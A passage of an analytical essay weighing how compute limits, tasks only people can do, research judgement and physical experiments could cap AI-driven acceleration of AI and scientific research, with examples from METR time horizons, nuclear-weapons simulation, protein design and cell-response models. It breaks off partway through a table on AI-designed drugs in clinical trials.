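Davidson's reply about more efficient algorithms could matter more than the value of σ. If each software improvement lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, the two inputs grow together and neither limits the other, even if σ is zero. The returns would then be the full 1.2 to 1.9, rather than a third of that.

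Sceptics reply that more efficient algorithms reduce the computing power an experiment needs only if the model's capability stays the same. An algorithm that halves the computing power needed to train today's best model also lets the developer train a better one with the original amount. If useful research requires models close to the best, experiments will need as much computing power as before. A developer could get around this for a time by not making its best models any larger and using the saved computing power for more experiments, though it might fall behind competitors.

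There is a further difficulty, which is that algorithms have improved far less for small models than for large ones.

### Innovations that pay off only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without the main innovations of recent years. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain in small models, even after adding other researchers' estimates for innovations the team had not tested.

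They attribute most of the difference to innovations that become more valuable as training runs grow. The most important is the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models. In their experiments, it was 7.9 times as efficient as its predecessor at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a higher one. They extrapolate that it would be 352 times as efficient at the size of a typical notable training run in 2023. A better balance between model size and training data multiplies efficiency by another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain they could explain.

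For the smaller training runs they considered, the total gain over the same period may have been only about 20-fold. Two of Davidson's replies are therefore weaker together than separately. He hopes that AI researchers can learn from small experiments and that better algorithms will greatly reduce the computing power experiments need, but that need has fallen most slowly for small experiments.

Small trials can also mislead. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory wasn't scarce, and its value became clear only as models grew. Conversely, Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

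Yet Gundlach and colleagues discovered the transformer's growing advantage by comparing small models of several sizes. A comparison at a single size would have missed it. This lends some support to Davidson's view, although they knew in advance that the transformer had succeeded, and their figure for 2023 extrapolates the trend about five orders of magnitude beyond their experiments.

Extrapolation also went wrong on the balance between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues used smaller models to work out how developers should spend a larger computing budget, and recommended too little data, which other researchers corrected in 2022. Later work traced the error partly to the small size of the models and partly to avoidable choices, such as leaving some of a model's parameters out of the count. More careful thinking could have fixed the avoidable part without more chips.

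Davidson argues from history that large experiments are not essential. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so there were enough chips for fewer and fewer experiments of nearly that size, but progress in algorithms didn't slow down. Josephson replies that "small" experiments have grown as well. A leading laboratory may now use hundreds of chips for a trial it considers small, and that can be enough to reveal which ideas will work at full scale.

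In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computing power went into developing 36 innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would have been possible with no more than eight modern chips, or with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. This supports Davidson less than it seems to, because counting innovations gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer.

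Barnett also found that, among innovations that took significant computing power, the amount used doubled every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used for training has grown four to five times a year. At those rates, after five years an innovation would take 32 times as much computing power and a training run at least 1,000 times as much. If these trends are right, experiments have to grow, but much more slowly than the largest models, and the truth lies between Whitfill and Wu's two versions. However, Barnett's figures show how much computing power researchers used, which may be more than they needed.

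### Progress without large experiments

Davidson's remaining reply is that AI researchers need only one route to better AI that doesn't depend on scarce chips. Better training data is the most promising candidate. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks much of what people call algorithmic progress has come from data. He notes that AI improved over the previous year with little growth in the computing power used for training, which better data would explain more easily than innovations that need large-scale training.

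Some of the most impressive savings in compute come from training a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. But the 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, and copying an existing model doesn't by itself produce a more capable one. AI researchers might do better by writing new exercises for models to practise on, although nobody knows how much that could help.

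One way around scarce computing power is enough only if progress along it doesn't run into another limit first. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary parts, where AI can improve only one of them. As in Amdahl's law, efficiency then rises only until the other part becomes the limit. They call this temporary rise a growth spurt. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

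Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that AI software will improve at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Ho expects chips to be a strong bottleneck but still gives a similar improvement a chance of about 15%, which is within Davidson's range.

### Measuring the bottleneck directly

Ho and Whitfill have called for experiments on AI research itself, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and seeing how much each discovers. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still wanted data from a trial of this kind, with random amounts of both labour and computing power. It would be expensive with human researchers, so they suggest using AI researchers instead.

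They also suggest a cheaper alternative, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would show which input is scarcer today but almost nothing about the ceiling. With equal weights, doubling the staff speeds up research by a factor of 1.41 if σ is 1, which means there is no ceiling, and by 1.38 if σ is 0.71, which means a ceiling of six times. No manager can guess precisely enough to tell these cases apart. With a hundred times the staff, the factors would be 10 and 3.9, which a trial could tell apart, but a trial of that size is practical only with AI systems as the researchers.

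The tools for this are starting to appear. *RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment that counts everything an AI researcher uses against a total budget, which experimenters can change while holding everything else constant. To estimate σ, they would have to vary the budgets for thinking and for experiments separately. TasteVal gave Opus 5.0 more thinking and the same chip time, but the range of thinking was far too narrow to reveal a ceiling.

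Ho and Whitfill also ask how well algorithms that succeed in small training runs work in large ones. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, say that settling this question will take more data. A full test requires training runs as large as those used for the biggest models, which only a few companies can afford. Those companies compare small and large runs every time they scale up a new method, so their private records probably already contain some of the evidence.

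## Research tasks that only people can do

An AI company with all the chips it wanted would still need human researchers for every step that AI cannot do. In Benjamin Jones's model, how much this slows research depends on the share of research tasks that machines can do, how productive machines are at those tasks, and how easily more output from one task can make up for less from another (the elasticity of substitution, σ).

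The 2.25-fold ceiling mentioned earlier assumed that machines became infinitely productive but took on no new tasks. The ceiling rises quickly if AI also takes over work that people do now. With a third of the budget initially going to machines and σ at 0.5, unlimited AI productivity would multiply the pace of research by these factors:

| Share of people's present tasks that AI takes over | Ceiling |
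|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |
| 99% | 22,500 |

AI therefore cannot produce a tenfold acceleration, which Jones takes as the mark of transformative AI, until it does just over half of people's tasks, however brilliant it is. Beyond that point, the more tasks AI does, the less brilliant it needs to be. If people now do half of all research tasks, AI that took over 60% of that half would have to make machines about 100 times as productive as they are today to reach a tenfold acceleration. If it took over 80%, ten times would be enough.

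The "machines" in this model include microscopes and particle accelerators. If AI did only half of the work that machines do now and none of the work that people do, the ceiling would be 1.44 instead of 2.25. Jones therefore expects much larger gains in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly every task is cognitive, than in particle physics or drug development.

The value of 0.5 for σ comes from a study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which found that inputs were complements in all of the hundreds of scientific and technological fields it covered. But the study measured how a team's results depend on the people in it, so it is only indirect evidence about what happens when AI takes over some of the tasks.

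### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli uses a similar model to ask whether AI research could cause a software intelligence explosion. AI can speed up its own development by becoming more capable or more efficient. Greater capability, as he defines it, means that AI can do a larger share of research tasks, α. Greater efficiency means that the same chips supply more AI labour for the tasks AI can already do.

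With L human researchers and unlimited AI labour, the most research a company can produce is

L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

measured by the number of researchers who would produce as much without AI. Take a company with 100 researchers and a σ of 0.61. If people must do 20% of the tasks, the ceiling is about 6,200 researchers. If they must do 10%, it is about 36,700, which is the almost sixfold rise mentioned earlier. Halving the human-only share lets the researchers spend twice as much time on each remaining task, which doubles the ceiling. It also makes the scarce tasks a smaller part of the whole process, which at this σ almost triples it again.

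The company gets close to the ceiling only if it has a great deal of AI labour. In Tadepalli's model, its 100 researchers and their AI systems would produce as much as this many researchers without AI:

| AI labour, in researchers | People do 20% of tasks | People do 10% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 990 | 1,100 |
| 1 million | 5,900 | 31,500 |
| Unlimited | 6,200 | 36,700 |

When 100 people work with AI labour worth 1,000 researchers, halving the share of tasks that only people can do, from 20% to 10%, adds only about a tenth to output, because together they can never do the work of more than 1,100 researchers. With a million AI workers, the same change makes output more than five times as large. But if the share stays at 20%, going from a million AI workers to an unlimited number adds almost nothing.

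An explosion therefore needs improvements in both efficiency and capability, and both must outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Tadepalli separates the returns to research into these two kinds. Each time the total research done so far doubles, the supply of AI labour must more than double (efficiency returns above 1), and so must the ceiling (capability returns above 1). AI never has to take over every task, as long as the share that only people can do shrinks fast enough.

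| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |

Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, each of which draws the uncertain inputs at random from ranges based on published estimates. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion.

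Efficiency returns are close to the level needed for an explosion because AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the staff of leading developers has grown about 2.4 times a year. The efficiency figure averages four estimates, the highest of which is 13 times the lowest. In the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, none explode, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The model also leaves out experiment compute, which could stop an explosion even if both returns were high. Counting experiment compute as a research input alongside staff would raise the estimated growth in inputs and lower the central estimate of efficiency returns to 0.8.

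Redesigning research to drop a task that only people can do would raise capability returns, because it shrinks the human-only share just as automating the task does. But capability returns are the only obstacle in 7% of the simulations, so even if redesign removed that obstacle every time, the proportion that explode would rise only from 49% to 56%. In the remaining 44%, the supply of AI labour grows too slowly, and redesign would help only if it got more research out of the same labour.

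### From the length of a task to the human-only share

All this depends on the capability estimate being roughly right. Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli infers the human-only share from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. He uses METR's test tasks to estimate how research time is spread over tasks of different lengths. Among these tasks, those longer than four hours account for 74% of the total hours. Above four hours, he assumes a Pareto distribution and estimates its exponent at 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon removes 1 − 2^(−1.31), or about 60%, of the work that only people can do.

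METR has measured times for only five of the 31 tasks that it estimates take at least eight hours, and the longest measured time is 18.5 hours. When Tadepalli fits the distribution to all tasks longer than one hour, the exponent falls to 0.52, and each doubling of the horizon removes only 30% of the remaining work. Capability returns would then be about 1.4. They would also stay above 1 if σ were zero and the exponent were 1.31, but they would fall to about 0.5 if σ were zero and the exponent were 0.52.

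METR's choice of tasks is a deeper problem. When it updated its collection in January, METR (2026) acknowledged that it had no rigid selection criteria. The mix of task lengths therefore reflects what its staff decided to build and could test, which may differ a lot from the mix in AI researchers' actual work. The tasks also have a clear scope, are scored automatically and require little outside context. People might still have to do research tasks without these features, even ones that take only an hour.

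Estimates of time horizons are uncertain, but estimates of their growth rate are less so. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human completion times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This uncertainty matters less for Tadepalli, who uses only the growth rate.

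However, equal growth in the time horizon may not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours. AI models probably moved through the two-to-30-minute range between 2023 and early 2025, and Tadepalli's estimate of horizon growth includes those years.

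Growth in time horizons has not slowed since then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, faster than the 4.3 months that Tadepalli uses. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

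### Six percent or seventy-four?

Under Tadepalli's distribution, a horizon of 27 hours leaves only about 6% of research work for people. If the horizon is off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, that share could be anywhere from 2% to 18%.

Anthropic's own estimate is far higher. The company divided its AI research and development into 378 categories of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and had its own models rate how far AI had taken over each one. Chan and colleagues report that the share of work Claude led, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, which left people leading the other 74%.

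The three months between the two measurements explain little of the gap. At the current rate of growth, the horizon in August would have been about 15 hours, which would leave people 13% of the work. Reliability probably explains more, since a company will hesitate to hand over a task that AI completes only half the time. Staff may also still lead some work that Claude could do, and much of a researcher's job has no answer that a computer can check.

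At σ = 0.61, a given number of researchers could support more than a thousand times as much research as they could without AI if the human-only share were 6%, but only about 2.2 times as much if it were 74%. Anthropic's figure is also falling more slowly than Tadepalli's method implies. At the rate he uses, the human-only share should shrink by almost two-thirds in five months, but the share of work that people led at Anthropic fell by a quarter over the same period.

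Anthropic's figure is the better measure of how much people slow research today, because it covers the actual work of an AI company. Time horizons may be more useful for predicting what will happen once companies trust AI with the tasks it can already do.

### How much a better model has to help

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more productive researchers become each time AI improves, which avoids having to list tasks. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. One unit on the index is the difference between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

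They estimate that each doubling of research effort has roughly doubled the efficiency of algorithms, and that this raises the index by about 4.5 units. For progress to sustain itself, those 4.5 units must roughly double research productivity, which takes a gain of about 15% per unit.

By one estimate, the actual productivity gain was about 9% per unit. Opus 4.8 scores 16 units higher than a model Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A gain of 9% per unit compounds to that fourfold increase over 16 units. To meet the threshold, research would have needed to become roughly ten times as productive.

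Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers were very probably exaggerating. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per unit. Coding is also just one part of research. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the benefit of each extra unit seems to be growing. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

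The 15% threshold could also be wrong, because its calculation assumes that research inputs triple each year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total inputs are now more than tripling each year, each doubling of effort produces less progress, and the threshold is above 15%.

More recent evidence suggests that AI is speeding up research considerably. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a 1.7-times speed-up from AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR saw no bottleneck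 that would prevent further acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A doubling of speed doesn't show that the threshold has been crossed, since progress can speed up and then stay at the faster pace.

### Automated tasks or redesigned research?

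METR's time horizons measure only automation, because the AI and the person attempt the same task. They can't show whether a laboratory still needs that task.

Anthropic's share is more ambiguous because it could rise without AI taking over any new work. Suppose researchers spend 20 hours a week writing reports, which AI cannot do, and 80 hours on other work, of which AI leads a quarter. AI's share is 20%. If the laboratory stops writing reports, the share rises to 25%. Anthropic's share would rise this way only if the company updates the weights as its staff change how they spend their time. Anthropic has published only the overall shares, so outsiders cannot distinguish the tasks that AI took over from any that staff dropped.

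Ordinary automation could account for a speed-up of about 1.7 times, which is METR's estimate. If AI did 26% of research tasks with unlimited productivity and people concentrated on the rest, research could be up to 1.8 times as fast at σ = 0.5. The two figures are close partly by luck, since AI labour is not unlimited and AI also helps people with the tasks they still lead. Still, the acceleration so far is not evidence that anyone has redesigned research to get around its bottlenecks.

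A company could redesign research to rely less on judgement and more on experiments. Suppose one in three of an experienced researcher's ideas works, compared with one in thirty of an AI system's. Without improving the AI's judgement, the company could make up the difference by having it test ten times as many ideas. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents can test many changes to AI software quickly and see which ones help. This approach is practical when each trial takes little time and computing power, but it won't work when each trial is a three-month training run.

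### Whether AI can learn research judgement quickly

Sceptics often say that picking promising ideas, an ability researchers call "taste", is the task that people will keep longest. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues that AI research consists of many skills that take real-world experience to learn, including designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running huge computing clusters. Much of the knowledge is in people's heads, and some depends on studies nobody has done yet.

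Reed considers what would happen if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud. He thinks that AI developers would need months of recordings, that their first attempt at training on them would fail, and that learning to use this new kind of data would take more time. Delays like these could make an intelligence explosion take several years longer.

Tom Davidson replies that AI could become able to learn from far less data. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo's self-driving cars needed, so far more efficient learning is clearly possible. He expects automated researchers to find a more efficient learning method quickly and to develop it mostly in digital environments, using a small amount of real-world data to check that it works.

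The teenager's example shows that a better method exists, but not that AI researchers could find it soon. Reed suspects that an automated researcher would be bad at finding new paradigms. Even people, who learn efficiently, take years to develop good research judgement, because they have to wait to see how projects turn out.

AI could shorten the wait for experience by pooling results from many projects. A person who follows 20 projects a year needs ten years to see 200 results, while a company that runs 2,000 a year gets that many in about five weeks and could train every copy of its AI on them. This works for projects that finish within days, but it helps much less with decisions whose consequences take years to appear, such as which line of research to build a company around.

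Tests of AI judgement give mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which a Claude model from April 2026 beat human researchers at choosing the next step in a research project 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They seem to be better at choosing the next step in an existing project than at deciding what is worth making.

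If Reed is right, how much this limits research depends on how much of research consists of judgement. If people had to keep doing 5% of the tasks for several years, unlimited AI labour could still raise output to at most about 2,200 times what the same researchers could produce without AI at σ = 0.61, or 72 times at σ = 0.3. Either limit would allow a huge acceleration before the lack of judgement stopped it.

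These ceilings assume that every researcher can do the remaining tasks. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for AI developers, says that his work depends on a few top experts in attacking AI systems, and that rushing it produces "slop". If only one researcher in ten has the judgement that the last 5% of tasks requires, each ceiling falls to a tenth of its value, and at σ = 0.3 the gain shrinks from 72 times to seven times.

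## Replacing physical experiments with simulation

In biology, chemistry and engineering, even an AI system with excellent research judgement has to find out whether its ideas work in the physical world. The Gradient describes a simple research process with two steps, summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. If AI takes over the summarising, people still have to do the pipetting before there can be another paper.

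A laboratory could use simulation to predict the results of some experiments and so run fewer physical ones. This is a form of redesign, whereas using a robot to do the pipetting automates an existing step.

### What a simulation needs

To replace an experiment, a simulation must be based on known physical laws or on enough data from similar experiments for a computer model to learn the pattern. Researchers must also be able to afford the computation and check the results against reality.

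Crash tests meet all these conditions. *The US Is Building a New Truck for Nukes* (Lee, 2026) describes how engineers at Sandia National Laboratories used rockets to drive a truck carrying mock nuclear weapons into a barrier, in the second and last full-scale crash test of the design. The engineers will use the data to build a simulation that covers many other kinds of crash. They understand the mechanics of bending metal well, and computing time costs less than trucks. The simulation may save them a hundred further crashes, but building it requires data from real ones.

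Knowing the laws is not enough if the calculation is too big. Physicists have had the equations that govern molecules since the 1920s, but solving them exactly quickly becomes infeasible as the number of particles grows. Describing 30 interacting particles that can each be in two states takes about a billion numbers, and describing 300 takes more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations, and must measure real molecules to learn which ones to trust. AI could help a great deal here, since inventing better approximations is intellectual work.

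Where the laws are unknown or too hard to use, a model has to learn from data. *AI for Biologists* (2026) reviews what such models have learned. Protein language models train on the amino acid sequences of proteins. Without being given the chemistry, they group amino acids by electric charge and by how strongly they repel water. Their predictions of how mutations affect a protein also correlate with laboratory measurements. The review treats as a separate question whether this knowledge extends to sequences and species outside the training data. That question matters most if models are to replace experiments, because researchers rarely need to repeat an experiment whose result they already have.

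### Predictive validity

An imperfect simulation can still be useful, but it has to rank candidates in roughly the right order. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) define predictive validity as how closely a test's ranking would match the ranking on the real outcome in a very large sample. They measure it with a correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the test score tracks the real outcome perfectly and 0 if the test is no better than chance. The definition applies equally to a computer simulation, a test on mice and an experienced chemist's gut feeling.

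Suppose the true quality of the candidates follows a bell curve, and a laboratory simulates n of them and picks the one with the highest score. If the score has a correlation of r with true quality, the winner's expected quality is

r · m(n)

where m(n) is the expected highest value among n random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 2.51 for 100 draws and 3.85 for 10,000. The table gives the winner's expected quality, in standard deviations above the average candidate.

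| Candidates simulated | r = 0.33 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.27 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 1 million | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 1 billion | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.5 |

Picking the best of 100 candidates with a simulator whose predictions have a 0.5 correlation with real results works about as well as picking the best of 10,000 with a correlation of 0.33. In both cases, the chosen candidate is better than only about 90% of all candidates. A laboratory could search a billion candidates with a simulator at 0.33 and still do worse than one that searched 100 with a simulator at 0.9. AI could make it practical to run a billion simulations, but making each simulation more accurate would help much more.

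Scannell and Bosley look at a slightly different quantity, the proportion of selected candidates that succeed when successes are rare. Over much of the range they examine, raising the correlation by 0.1 helps more than testing ten times as many candidates. At a correlation of 0.5, the formula above gives the same result for 10,000 candidates, but in a small search, such as one with 100 candidates, testing ten times as many helps more.

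The formula assumes that the correlation is as strong among the highest scores as elsewhere. If a simulator occasionally makes very large errors, a big search will turn up candidates that it badly overrates, and the winner may be much worse than the table suggests. Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with distributions other than the bell curve and often, but not always, got similar results.

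Research spending per new drug rose almost a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, after inflation, even though several research tasks became much faster or cheaper. Combinatorial chemistry made a chemist perhaps 800 times as productive at synthesising molecules during the 1980s and 1990s, DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster, and the cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein fell tenfold. One hypothesis is that drug companies used up their best tests. A test that predicts well soon leads to a good treatment, after which there is little reason to keep working on that disease. Companies then move on to diseases with worse tests, and even a small drop in how well a test predicts results in patients can cancel a large gain in speed. This hypothesis is hard to confirm because nobody directly measures how well most tests predict those results.

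Running several weak simulators in sequence can be less effective than running one accurate simulator. In one of Scannell and Bosley's calculations, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 to real outcomes finds one success for every 14 candidates, while three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6, need 70 candidates per success. Adding a second test can even make selection worse if it agrees closely with the first but only weakly with real outcomes. This is a risk with AI models trained on the same data, which are likely to share mistakes.

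### Simulating first and testing afterwards

Most laboratories don't stake everything on the top score. They send a shortlist for physical testing, which makes even a mediocre simulator valuable.

Suppose a laboratory simulates 10,000 candidates, then tests the 100 with the highest scores in an experiment that reveals their true quality. If the correlation between score and true quality is 0.5, the best candidate tested will on average be about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. Without the simulator, the laboratory would have to test about 3,000 randomly chosen candidates to find one that good. Even at a correlation of 0.33, the simulator replaces about 900 experiments. It cuts the number of experiments by 97% at the higher correlation and 90% at the lower, but the laboratory still has to run 100 in either case.

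When simulation reduces the physical experiments needed for each result from thirty to one, the same laboratory can produce many more results, though its equipment still limits how many.

### Nuclear weapons without test explosions

The United States has gone furthest in replacing an experiment with calculation. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 1,054 US explosive nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992. At the height of the Cold War, there was about one a week (Physics Today, 2016). The last took place in Nevada on 23 September 1992 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Divider, 30 years later*, 2022). Congress and President George H. W. Bush then agreed on a nine-month halt, Bill Clinton extended it, and the country has not exploded a nuclear weapon since.

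Before 1992, nuclear weapon designers designed a weapon, exploded it and used what they learned in the next design. After testing stopped, the Department of Energy (2017) explains, its scientists had to understand explosions in much more depth. They broke the operation of a weapon down into a sequence of steps, studied each step with computer models and experiments, and combined the steps in large simulation codes. Physics Today (2015) reported officials as saying that they understood the weapons better than they had in the days of underground testing.

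This success depended on physical experiments as well as fast computers. According to the Department of Energy (2010), its laboratories check their simulations against the results of past nuclear tests and against new experiments with conventional explosives. The programme also built experimental facilities that exist nowhere else. So the scientists eliminated full nuclear explosions by doing more experiments of other kinds. They are also still short of computing power. In July 2026 the agency in charge of the weapons, NNSA (2026), presented plans for two more supercomputers at Los Alamos.

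The data from old nuclear tests is probably the hardest part for anyone else to copy. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports that specialists think other countries would resume full tests if the United States did, and could then catch up on nuclear knowledge. If simulation did not need test data, new explosions would teach those countries little. President Trump suggested in late 2025 that testing might restart, though in December the Congressional Research Service still found it unclear whether policy would change.

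The archive also suits this task unusually well. The main question is whether a weapon of an already tested design still works after decades of storage, which requires less extrapolation from the data than a completely new design would. Nobody has exploded a weapon to check the simulations, so the evidence that they are right about a whole ageing weapon comes from its parts, old tests and the judgement of the people who run the programme.

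AI researchers could have written the simulation codes much faster than people did, but they could not have worked out the results of the 1,054 explosions by reasoning alone.

### Designing proteins that bind

Protein design is the best case so far for simulation based on data. The usual task is to design a small protein that binds to a chosen target, such as a protein involved in a disease. Early projects had to make and test 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find a few that worked, according to *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026). Recent methods need tens or hundreds.

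In Shanehsazzadeh's study, two Claude models ran the whole protein design process with no human input into any design decision. They read about each target, installed public design software, generated candidates and ranked them by how confidently other models predicted that they would bind to the target. Each campaign delivered 30 designs per target. A campaign against a single target took 24 hours and had a computing budget of $10,000. Two outside laboratories then made the proteins and measured whether they bound.

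Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound to their targets. Among the designs that the AI had ranked first for each target, 49% bound, so the ranking helped predict which designs would work, though about half of the top choices still failed. For RBX1, a target that had recently been the subject of an open competition, 28 of the AI's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 competition entries. The AI's best design bound more than ten times as tightly as the competition's winner.

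Failures come in clusters, so testing ten designs does not almost guarantee a success, as it would if each had an independent 27% chance. No design bound to a target called MBP, although at that success rate the chance of even 30 failures in a row would be less than one in ten thousand. The simulation was apparently wrong about something these designs had in common, and only laboratory tests could reveal the error.

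OpenAI had a lower success rate with a more general approach. Its *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes designs that its language models produced by reasoning and writing code. Of 322 designs based on GPT-6.2's structures, 35 (10.9%) bound, including at least one for each of five targets. Specialised biology models supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. A 凤凰网 news report, *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares this with the 19% that the developers of the specialised model RFdiffusion originally reported. The comparison is loose because success depends heavily on the choice of targets.

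GPT-6 did much better when it started from antibodies that already worked. It redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 70% of the 182 new versions bound their targets. For fragments of five therapeutic antibodies, 66% of 272 new versions still bound. As with ageing warheads, predictions are more reliable close to an example somebody has already tested.

Computational scores cannot replace these laboratory tests. In one computational benchmark, 43.7% of an unreleased OpenAI model's designs met the requirements, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's, but nobody has shown that the OpenAI model's proteins do better in the laboratory. In an earlier project with the company Retro Biosciences, OpenAI described computer-only evaluations of protein models as "often of limited value".

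Binding is also not enough to make a drug. A protein can bind to its target without changing what the target does, and a drug has to work in a whole body. Shanehsazzadeh's team didn't determine the structure of any bound design experimentally, so even how the successful proteins attach is a prediction.

### Predicting how cells respond

Simulation has so far done much worse with cells, which contain thousands of kinds of protein that affect one another. Biologists would like to predict how turning one gene up or down changes the activity of all the others. A model that could do this reliably would replace a huge number of experiments. Several research groups have trained large models on data from millions of cells to make these predictions.

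Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven such models. They used data from an experiment in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a line of cancer cells. They trained the models on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then tested their predictions for the other 62 pairs.

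The competing method was very simple. If turning up gene A doubles the activity of a third gene and turning up gene B triples it, the method predicts that turning up both will raise it sixfold. All seven models made substantially larger errors than this method did.

The simple method does well because genes usually act independently. The team found a clear departure from independence in 5,035 of 124,000 possible combinations of a gene pair and a third gene, or about 4%. Biologists would most like to know about these departures, and the simple method can never predict one. But the large models were no better at finding them than a method that always predicts no change.

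For single genes they had not been trained on, none of the models consistently beat a method that always predicts the average effect. A simple model trained on similar experiments in a different type of cell worked best. Data from experiments in which people had changed something helped, but data from millions of undisturbed cells helped very little. A model trained only on undisturbed cells may never learn cause and effect.

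A Pfizer study, *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), also found a simple method that beat the best large models. *Systema* found that simple averages performed about as well as leading models on data from ten experiments. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, but not every repeat of the comparison is as limited.

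The dispute is unresolved. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that several newer comparisons use measures on which the large models do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out". In November 2026, *AI for Biologists* still counted one of the seven models, Geneformer, as a success, because later experiments supported the treatment targets it had suggested for a heart muscle disease. Even a model with low predictive validity will sometimes be right, and if researchers test its best suggestions in the laboratory, it can be useful without replacing any of those tests.

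Drug developers would also need to predict the effects of chemicals, which is harder than predicting those of changing a gene. None of the rival models compared in *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* could make predictions about chemicals at all.

### AI-designed drugs in clinical trials

If AI is good at predicting how molecules behave and bad at predicting how cells and bodies respond, AI-designed drugs should do well in early trials and no better than usual in later ones. The available figures fit this pattern. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted results up to the end of 2023:

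| Trial phase | What it mainly tests | Successes | Compared with the industry's past average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Safety and dose | 21 of 24 | Well above |
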